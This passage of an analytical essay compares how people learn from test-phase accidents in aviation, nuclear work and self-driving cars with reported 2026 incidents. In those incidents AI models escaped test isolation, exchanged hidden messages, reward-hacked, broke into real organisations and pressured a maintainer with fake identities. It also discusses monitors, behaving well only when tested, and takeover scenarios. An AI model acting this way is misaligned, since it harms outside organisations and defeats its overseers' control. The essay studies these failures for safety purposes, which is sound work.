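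Even ideas that are new to airliners usually have a record of use elsewhere. Manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Air forces accept more accidents than airlines do, so military pilots had taken much of the early risk.

Downer's test case is Concorde, a supersonic airliner that differed from the standard design in almost every respect. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash in 2000. Downer calculates that this made Concorde about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners and concludes that regulators were wrong about its safety. One crash is too little evidence for that conclusion. It is compatible, by a standard statistical calculation, with a true rate anywhere between one crash in 9,000 flights and one in two million. Before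 the crash, the same reasoning would have made Concorde look perfectly reliable. Downer's more general point still holds, because nobody could know from so few flights how safe Concorde was.

He thinks nuclear reactors have the same problem, because there are too few of them and their designs vary too much. So the makers of any new technology cannot show in advance that it will almost never fail. They cannot rely on aviation's record either. If they change their design substantially, they must start building their own record again almost from scratch.

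Designers may not have to prove that a system won't fail if they can limit the damage when it does. Downer notes that regulators of jetliners and reactors define safety mainly by how rarely a disaster will happen, rather than by how much harm it would do. Los Alamos and the Asilomar conference focused instead on limiting the harm. At Pajarito, distance protected the crews however often their assemblies went wrong. But designers can choose the right distance or barrier only if they know roughly how bad the worst failure could be.

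### When an accident can teach

Together with the earlier cases, this history suggests five conditions under which people can learn from an accident.

- The harm has to be bounded. Distance kept Lady Godiva's crew safe from the 1957 burst that ended the machine's use.
- Somebody has to notice the failure in time. In the fialuridine trial, the liver damage became apparent too late to save five patients.
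- Investigators have to find enough of the cause to know what to change. NASA never identified the spark that started the Apollo fire, but it knew what had made the fire deadly.
- The next system has to resemble the last one. The European guideline that followed TGN1412 did little for the volunteers in Rennes, whose drug had seemed more ordinary.
- Somebody has to be able to halt the work. After Castle Bravo the United States carried on with its tests, and even a partial ban took years.

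Before the first trial, people can put distance or barriers around an experiment, install instruments, set up record-keeping and give someone the power to stop it. It is harder to ensure that lessons from earlier accidents still apply when designers are changing the technology quickly, because each new version resembles the old ones less.

Even when all five conditions hold, people may not learn. All five held after Daghlian's accident, yet the laboratory's leaders let hand assembly continue until Slotin's.

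## Has AI had test-phase accidents, and did rules follow?

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Her death was a test-phase accident because Uber was still developing the driving system it had fitted to the car. Herzberg had no part in the test, unlike the people who died at Los Alamos, at SL-1 and in the Apollo cabin, who were all there to do a job.

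The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its test operators routinely encountered them. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

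The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had removed several protections that might have made up for it. The company switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Nine lost their jobs and nine received more training.

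IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also reports that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. Most were minor rear-end collisions. The 18 phone violations were a closer precursor to the fatal crash than any of these, because they had already shown Uber that its safety drivers, the last safeguard, often weren't watching the road.

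### From one company's fixes to a federal order

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend its permission. Testing resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and an alarm sounded if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Volvo's braking system stayed on. Uber's system now braked even when it could only make a crash less severe, and it took into account that people might cross anywhere. When Uber simulated the accident with newer software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation is weak evidence because the engineers already knew what the car had to avoid.

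Public rules came more slowly. In November 2019, twenty months after the crash, the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, require a safety report from every company testing automated cars on public roads. It also recommended that Arizona review a company's safety plan before allowing it to test. It criticised the state for not having set up such a process since the crash. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so neither was binding.

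NHTSA issued its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) on 29 June 2021, three years and three months after Herzberg's death. The order required 108 companies to report certain crashes within 24 hours, and was initially set to last three years, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). It was the first federal requirement of its kind and covered vehicles still being tested, according to King & Spalding's *NHTSA to Require Reporting of Crashes Involving SAE Automation Levels 2+* (2021).

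The order is a doubtful example of a rule made in response to an accident. It also covers driver-assistance features in ordinary cars, so NHTSA had other reasons to issue it. It requires companies to report crashes after they happen, while the NTSB had wanted companies to explain beforehand how they would prevent them.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have also had test-phase accidents. In July and August 2026, two leading developers and a British government institute disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, evaluators ask a model to break into a practice target so they can judge how dangerous the model would be if misused. They usually switch off some of the public version's safeguards to measure everything the model can do, so the safety of the test depends heavily on keeping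 the model away from real systems.

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated and exchanged messages between runs that should have been separate. The models also broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this, mainly while looking for ways to cheat on its test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another.

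The models obtained some private data and many credentials from Hugging Face. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products. The harm was therefore limited, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because nobody had directed the models to do any of it.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the models. One of its teams saw models exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was, so they repaired the damage and let the tests resume. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company's investigators connected the intrusion to its models the next day.

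OpenAI already had a better alarm in its automated monitors, which read the step-by-step reasoning that its models write out, but it had not applied them to these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Los Alamos also had safety equipment in 1945 but did not require anyone to use it.

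After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with access to tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

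### What Anthropic and the British institute found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the internet connection open, although the models had been told that they had no connection and that everything was a simulation.

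In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. The oldest of the three models involved carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped once it realised this. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

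Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the model's own aims or judgement. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it still blamed poor operational security but also named two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second account is more convincing, because an open connection explains how a model could reach a real company but not why one continued after recognising that the company was real.

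The search had also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic discloses in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found it in August while gathering records for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The British case came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise. In ten of them, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

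AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test.

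These actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests. A public warning was evidently not enough to make another expert organisation recheck its tests within the week. But AISI had little detail to work from. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more information, and OpenAI did not publish its technical report until 26 August.

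### Accidents and staged tests

All these break-ins were accidents in the same sense as the destruction of BORAX-I, the reactor that Argonne blew up on purpose in 1954, because they went beyond what was planned. The evaluators had planned for attacks on practice targets, not on real organisations. Even AISI, which intended its models to use the internet, did not intend them to attack the people they found there.

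In a staged test, by contrast, researchers create the conditions for bad behaviour and keep the consequences artificial. In one such test, run after the summer's incidents, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that could be passed by cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI cases. The model broke out of its simulated confinement and attacked simulated companies. The same model before this training did nothing as severe, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

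This is better evidence about causes than any of the accidents, because the researchers changed one thing and compared the results. But they chose 80 bad tasks and put them all into one model, so the result doesn't indicate how often an ordinary model would behave this way. A staged test also leaves out the people around the model. It could not have revealed that one OpenAI team had seen the warning signs while the people handling the security problem failed to recognise them.

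Counting staged tests as accidents overstates how much harm AI has done in testing, but dismissing them as artificial means giving up the only safe way to study failures that are too dangerous to let happen for real. Some researchers think nobody could survive the most dangerous AI failure.

Developers also find faults during training, before anyone is hurt. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to reward-hack, or earn rewards without doing the task properly. It had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and piling up disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. In April the company stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

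These were near misses like those airlines collect. Anthropic had been building tools to catch them since Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model whose habit of cheating the company had noticed only late in training. The tools helped, but by spring 2026 staff were creating tasks faster than they could check them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the flawed tasks it missed contributed to the summer's break-ins.

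### Accidents that nobody notices

In the earlier cases, a blue flash, an explosion, a fire or six sick men made the accident obvious. An AI model can break into a company without anybody noticing, so the delay between an accident and a rule has to include the time it takes to discover the accident.

| Accident | First break-in or attack | Evaluators connect it to their tests | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
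| AISI | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 3 days |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| Anthropic, first three | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

Of the five conditions for learning from an accident, these tests met the condition of noticing it in time least well. Anthropic found its first three cases only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. Its long delays don't mean it was the least careful developer, since a company that never searched its records would have no delays to report.

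In each of these evaluations, at least some models faced a task that was impossible, or looked impossible because the evaluators had set it up wrongly, and kept trying other routes. Anthropic now addresses this by asking outside testers to confirm that every task can be solved. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

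### Laws that came before the accidents

Several laws already require AI developers to report serious incidents, or soon will. Most of them predate the accidents of 2026.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
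| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law is the best documented. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reports that legislators proposed it in January 2025 and the governor signed it that September. That was almost ten months before OpenAI's disclosure. The law firm Fisher Phillips traces the law's approach to a policy blueprint from the governor, which favoured gathering evidence and disclosing risks over prescribing controls. So no accident seems to have prompted the law. It came from foresight, like the limits on genetic engineering that biologists agreed at Asilomar.

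The other laws have much the same history. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the same month as OpenAI's disclosure, so there was almost certainly too little time for the incident to shape the law.

These laws apply mainly to the largest developers. California's thresholds are annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to McKay in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. New York's law uses the same revenue figure and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

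It is less clear whether the laws cover failures before release, though California's does in principle. Its incident reports must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model (statute as published by CounselStack). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

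But California's definition of an incident is narrow. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the 2026 break-ins. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists another category, for models that deliberately evade their developer's safeguards. The statute limits this category to cases that materially increase catastrophic risk, and excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out. OpenAI had designed its tests to bring out hacking but not escape, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face incident qualifies. The February training fault at Anthropic almost certainly would not.

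Even when a developer files a report, other developers may learn nothing from it. According to Sidley's copy of the bill, SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, although state officials may share them with legislators and the federal government. Confidentiality encourages candour and keeps security flaws from people who could exploit them, but it also means AISI, for example, would not have learned about the danger from a report OpenAI had filed only in California.

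The European law has a different gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the duty to report may not have applied to it.

### Bills that followed within days

Members of the US Congress responded quickly to the accidents, but so far only with bills. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a bipartisan group introduced a bill that cited the incident, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes one sponsor,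 Ted Lieu, on the need to prevent "catastrophic harm". A second bill, on security standards for AI agents, followed on 3 September, according to Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026).

The shutdown bill would not have helped much with the accidents that inspired it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all stopped their own tests soon after they understood what was happening. The delay came before they understood it. The power to order a shutdown would matter more if a developer refused to stop.

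Accidents were not always the main motive for these bills. Senators from both parties were working on another safety bill in September. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse attributes that bill largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. None of these bills had become law by early December.

### Evaluators inside the companies

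The developers have also let outsiders examine their work more closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies had a say in which confidential information METR could publish, but METR added a statement that, except where its report noted otherwise, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. That statement is useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether the information removed was a trade secret or a sign of danger.

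The pilot took place while the January break-in was still unnoticed in Anthropic's records, so access to a company's models does not guarantee that evaluators will find its accidents. Outside review eventually helped, because Anthropic found the case while preparing records for METR.

In October Anthropic went further and gave METR staff the same kind of access to internal systems as its own employees have (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). The arrangement covers six people, according to the company's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information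 and ask them to delay publication (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

These rights are stronger than a company's promise to investigate itself, but weaker than those of the NTSB, which has a mandate from Congress to investigate accidents and publish its findings. Uber could not have ended the NTSB's investigation by cancelling a contract, and the NTSB's chairman was free to describe Uber as an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). An evaluator that hopes to keep its access might soften its criticism without being asked.

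AI developers also rely heavily on one evaluator. METR investigated the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and both Anthropic and AISI planned to have METR review their incidents. This lets METR compare accidents across organisations, as the NTSB does, but if METR makes a mistake or misses something, it could affect all three reviews.

### Company fixes so far

Small AI failures have so far produced company fixes much more readily than public rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI halted the affected tests within hours or days of recognising the problem and introduced new procedures within about five weeks. Their response was comparable to the one at Los Alamos after Slotin's accident. If OpenAI's monitoring requirement lasts, it counts as a safety rule because it constrains later work, though only at OpenAI.

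Anthropic has extended its rules a little further by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to the new practices. A developer can enforce such conditions by withholding its models, much as the National Institutes of Health could withhold grants, but the conditions do not bind competitors.

Nobody can yet judge whether the fixes will last. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026), Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. It then paused some training for several weeks, and most of that training had resumed by the end of August. OpenAI was restarting some of its research at about the same time. Four months after the disclosures, neither company had been publicly tested on whether it would keep the new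 limits if they delayed an important release.

The Uber case is old enough to compare response times. The company changed its cars and procedures within nine months, while the federal government took more than three years to require crash reports. Uber and OpenAI could both act quickly because they controlled the tests. They could also have taken many of these precautions earlier, since Uber had once put two people in every car and OpenAI already had the monitors.

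## Would AI allow a first serious accident that people survive?

After each of the 2026 break-ins, people could still stop the model, read the records and change their tests. Some researchers expect that an AI system will eventually fail in a way that prevents people from doing any of this. If they are right, people could survive and learn from many smaller AI accidents and still have no second chance after the worst one.

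The worry predates today's AI models. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described existential risks, which could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its future. He argued that people cannot manage these risks by trial and error, because a single error would leave nobody able to learn from it. Wildavsky had earlier defended trial and error, but he made an exception for errors like this.

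Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". This is the first time anyone runs an AI system in conditions where nobody could undo the result if the system is misaligned. His argument has four premises:

- Some AI system will be able to take control from people irreversibly.
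- Its first run in those conditions will differ in important ways from every earlier test.
- If it is misaligned, it will use the opportunity.
- Nobody will then be able to correct the error.

Critics dispute all four. The argument also allows for smaller accidents beforehand, so the disagreement is mostly about whether people would learn enough from them.

### Could one system take control?

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the phrase to the first time AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if it tries. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do, because they can no longer count on it being too weak to succeed. Carlsmith thinks it is not obvious that any single system will ever reach that position, and he thinks people should work to prevent it. He distinguishes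 four ways AI could have the advantage.

| Who could take over | How hard Carlsmith thinks it is to avoid |
|---|---|
| One system acting alone | Possible to avoid if everyone else stays strong enough to stop it |
| Several systems acting together | Harder, because people may rely on some of those systems as guards |
| Many systems seeking power separately within a short period | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
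| Many systems seeking power separately over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to correct each case |

People may need AI's help to stay strong enough to resist an AI takeover. Defending a network against a highly capable AI hacker might take an equally capable AI defender, and supervising an AI assistant whose work people don't understand could also take an equally capable AI. The AIs doing this work might then be able to take over together, even if none of them could do so alone. Carlsmith thinks AI will probably reach this point if development continues unabated.

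He also suggests delaying it by using simpler tools as guards where people can verify how those tools behave, or by denying AI systems private channels for making plans. The second is already hard to carry out. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, models exchanged messages between runs that should have been separate.

AI systems might not need to communicate to act at around the same time. A war or natural disaster could give many of them the same opportunity, and one system's attempt could lead others to try. If two attempts come six months apart, people may have recovered from the first before they face the second, but a few days would probably not be enough.

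A takeover by one system is therefore the easiest version of the premise to doubt. A takeover by a group is harder to rule out, but it requires several systems to be misaligned at the same time.

People may also face more than one critical try. As Carlsmith points out, they could get through the first and then build something more powerful. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AI carries an independent 2% chance of irreversible failure. The chance of surviving *n* generations is then 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% after ten and 49% after thirty-five. If the risk instead halves with each generation, the chance of never failing never falls below about 96%. Surviving once would therefore not be enough unless people also became much better at preventing such failures.

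### How much would weaker systems teach?

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied to *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of confusing this with the claim that people cannot learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal that way, as they do in other fields. He also conceded that nothing would force a developer to solve the problem before going ahead. He thought this made the task much harder for institutions, though not much harder scientifically.

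The criticism was only partly fair, because *AGI Ruin* does say that people can gather information from weaker systems. In *Irretrievability*, posted on 4 May 2026, Yudkowsky denied ever having said that people must solve alignment by theory alone. He argued that experiments help but may not help enough, because people can safely experiment only on systems too weak to take over.

His example is Mars Observer, an American space probe launched in 1992. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost perfectly. NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. No test on Earth had reproduced the probe's eleven months in space. The best explanation for the loss is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve and built up during that time, then exploded when the engine's fuel system came back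 into use.

Carlsmith's counterexample also comes from NASA. The Moon landing succeeded on the first attempt because people had learned enough in similar situations where less was at stake. Two months before Apollo 11, for instance, the Apollo 10 crew flew a lunar module to within about 15 km of the Moon's surface. Apollo 11 still had to make the final descent, land and take off again, but another crew had already flown most of the route.

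The two missions differ in how closely anyone could rehearse them, and AI looks most difficult in this respect. A full rehearsal would give an AI system a chance to take control. If the chance is real, the rehearsal is itself a critical try, and if it is fake, the system may behave well because it recognises the fake. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, since a dishonest person might also repay the ten dollars.

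That difficulty is, for now, less severe than the comparison suggests. In the 2026 incidents, some of Anthropic's models kept treating real companies as simulated ones, so current models cannot always tell a test from the real thing. Until they can, researchers can still learn from realistic simulations. That may not be long, because the skills that make a model useful also help it work out whether it is being tested.

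The disagreement is therefore about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still apply to systems that could take control, which neither side has measured. Christiano's distinction rebuts the claim that experiments are useless, but it doesn't establish that they will be sufficient. Careful people can miss something, as Yudkowsky's space probe shows, but the example doesn't show how often they would miss something fatal.

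### Would a misaligned system use its chance?

A misaligned system would have reason to seize control even if it didn't hate anyone, because control helps with almost any aim. A system that people can switch off may fail at its task, and one with more money or computing power can usually do more.

But a system can be misaligned without seeking power. It might be lazy, flatter its users or cheat on its tasks, and these faults need not lead to a takeover. The 2026 models broke into real organisations mainly while trying to complete narrow tasks, with no sign of a wider plan. Carlsmith says the danger of a critical try depends on how hard it is to give AI motives that do not lead it to seize power, and he leaves open how hard that is.

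The break-ins support both sides. They show that a model can do serious harm to achieve a small goal, which makes it seem more likely that a model that cheats would go on to seize resources. But Anthropic's newest model stopped once it realised its target was real, so such harm is not inevitable.

If capabilities grow gradually, a model might also try to deceive its developers before it is good at deception, or try to escape before it can survive outside their systems. Developers would catch some of these attempts and learn from them. Short product lives could make early attempts more likely, because a misaligned model that expects its developer to replace it in a few months has a reason to act soon.

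Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* predicts that some of the most serious problems will appear only in systems that are already dangerous. A system that understands its position well enough to deceive people may also understand that it should wait. Developers would then catch only the systems that are impatient or plan badly, and might mistake the absence of further failures for success.

Gradual change does not guarantee enough time either. Yudkowsky uses the example of France, which spent the 1930s building the Maginot Line, a series of fortifications on its eastern border, but left the Ardennes forest lightly defended. In May 1940 German troops came through the forest over several days. France could watch them arrive but could not rebuild its defences before more came. Gradual change helps only if people can respond faster than the danger grows, and in the four main cases they took between eleven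 months and ten years to turn an accident into a working or formal rule.

### Could anyone put the mistake right?

People can correct an AI system only if they keep some means of doing so. In November 1982, engineers sent new software to Viking 1, an American lander that had worked on Mars for six years, to improve how it used its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, so NASA could not send a correction and never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a repair mechanism cannot fix an error that disables it.

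Viking's engineers disabled their repair mechanism by accident, while an AI system trying to take control would have a reason to disable one deliberately. Developers could guard against this with a mechanism that the model cannot reach, such as a switch that cuts the power to its computers. The assemblies at Pajarito had two independent shutdown devices for a similar reason. A power switch works well against a model that runs only in its developer's data centre, but it would not stop copies running elsewhere.

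A more hopeful reply is that a system trying to take over might also get only one critical try. It would have to defeat people the first time, without a full rehearsal, and it could make mistakes. It could still succeed, as Germany's attack through the Ardennes did in 1940. But a failed takeover would be an accident that people survived, and it might be the most instructive one AI could produce.

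A failed attempt by one AI system would protect people only if they then prevented later systems from trying again, and Los Alamos let hand assembly continue for nine months after Daghlian's accident. Misaligned AI also has to succeed only once, so people would have to stop every attempt.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's largest effects to take decades rather than arrive in a single decisive moment, because companies have to build applications, test them and reorganise their work around them. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Factories needed nearly forty years to get much benefit from electric power, as owners had to redesign the buildings first.

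Narayanan and Kapoor think people should aim to limit the power that AI systems acquire, however capable those systems become. Yudkowsky starts from a system that already has enough power to take over, and asks whether it is aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent a system from gaining that much power, because a company would not let it make important decisions until it had worked reliably on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

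They put most of the responsibility for accidents on the companies that build and use AI. They expect that market forces will often give those companies enough reason to be careful, and that regulation will fill the gaps. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, and which led to new curbs on trading.

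They acknowledge that this might not be enough. Competition could be so intense that companies neglect safety. One company might be so large that it could do enormous damage before going out of business, for instance if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and wiped their data. Or an agent run by an obscure user might escape and copy itself. They treat that last possibility as a misalignment problem, and call catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" risk they discuss.

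They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero, and that more research could settle it. They compare this to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the doubt. The comparison works less well for AI, because astronomers could track the asteroid without affecting its path. Developers learn about AI largely by building it, which might cause the danger they are trying to measure.

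Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a model's internal workings, using other AI systems to look for deception, and adding defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity. These methods are useful, but developers don't always use them. OpenAI had not applied its monitors to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

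The 2026 accidents also count against their argument that the speed of research matters less because AI's risks come mainly from its use in the world. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It reached another company's systems without having gone through the gradual process of earning trust that they describe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show that testing misses things too. A tool for detecting sepsis in hospitals looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in long conversations, which its developers apparently had not expected anyone to have. People noticed both failures and could correct them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but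 neither system was trying to hide anything.

Their main recommendation is resilience, which means preparing to limit the harm from unpredictable shocks. They favour early-warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger network defences. These measures would help whichever side is right. They also support wider access to powerful models, including open releases, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Competition and open access may make ordinary AI safer while leaving nobody able to stop every copy of a dangerous system.

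In November 2026 they restated their position with a third researcher in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. They describe alignment as only one of many defences and resilience as the most neglected.

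They also take seriously recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought a gradual increase in automation more likely than a sudden breakthrough. They have not abandoned that view in the new statement, but the three researchers now plan to measure progress towards self-improvement to give people early warning of its effects. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written, and conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended research.

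That evidence is only partly reassuring. The same researchers say AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and much of the work of improving AI is of this kind. An agent that cannot write a good paper might still help its developer's staff work much faster. Faster research would shorten the time between models, leaving people less time to learn from an accident, though it would not by itself speed up hospitals or factories.

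### The five conditions applied to AI

People learned from accidents with other technologies when the harm was limited, somebody noticed in time, investigators found enough of the cause, the next system resembled the last, and somebody could stop the work. AI meets some of these conditions better than nuclear reactors did, and others much worse.

At Pajarito, a quarter of a mile of canyon limited the harm whatever went wrong with an assembly. The closest equivalent for AI is to run a model on computers with no outside connection. In 2026 this isolation failed at OpenAI, and a misunderstanding at Anthropic left a connection open. The damage stayed small partly because the models were pursuing narrow tasks. Isolation is also harder to maintain than distance, because most of a model's commercial value comes from letting it act on other systems.

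Noticing a failure becomes much harder if the system conceals it. Plutonium behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a misaligned AI system might behave well only when it detects a test. The value of a successful test then depends on how often a misaligned system would also pass. Suppose developers start with a 10% suspicion that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned one would pass only a fifth of the time, a pass reduces the suspicion to

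(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2.2%.

If a misaligned model would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the model is misaligned only to about 9.5%. More tests of the same kind add little if the model recognises them all as tests. Developers would learn more from evidence the model cannot easily control, such as its internal workings.

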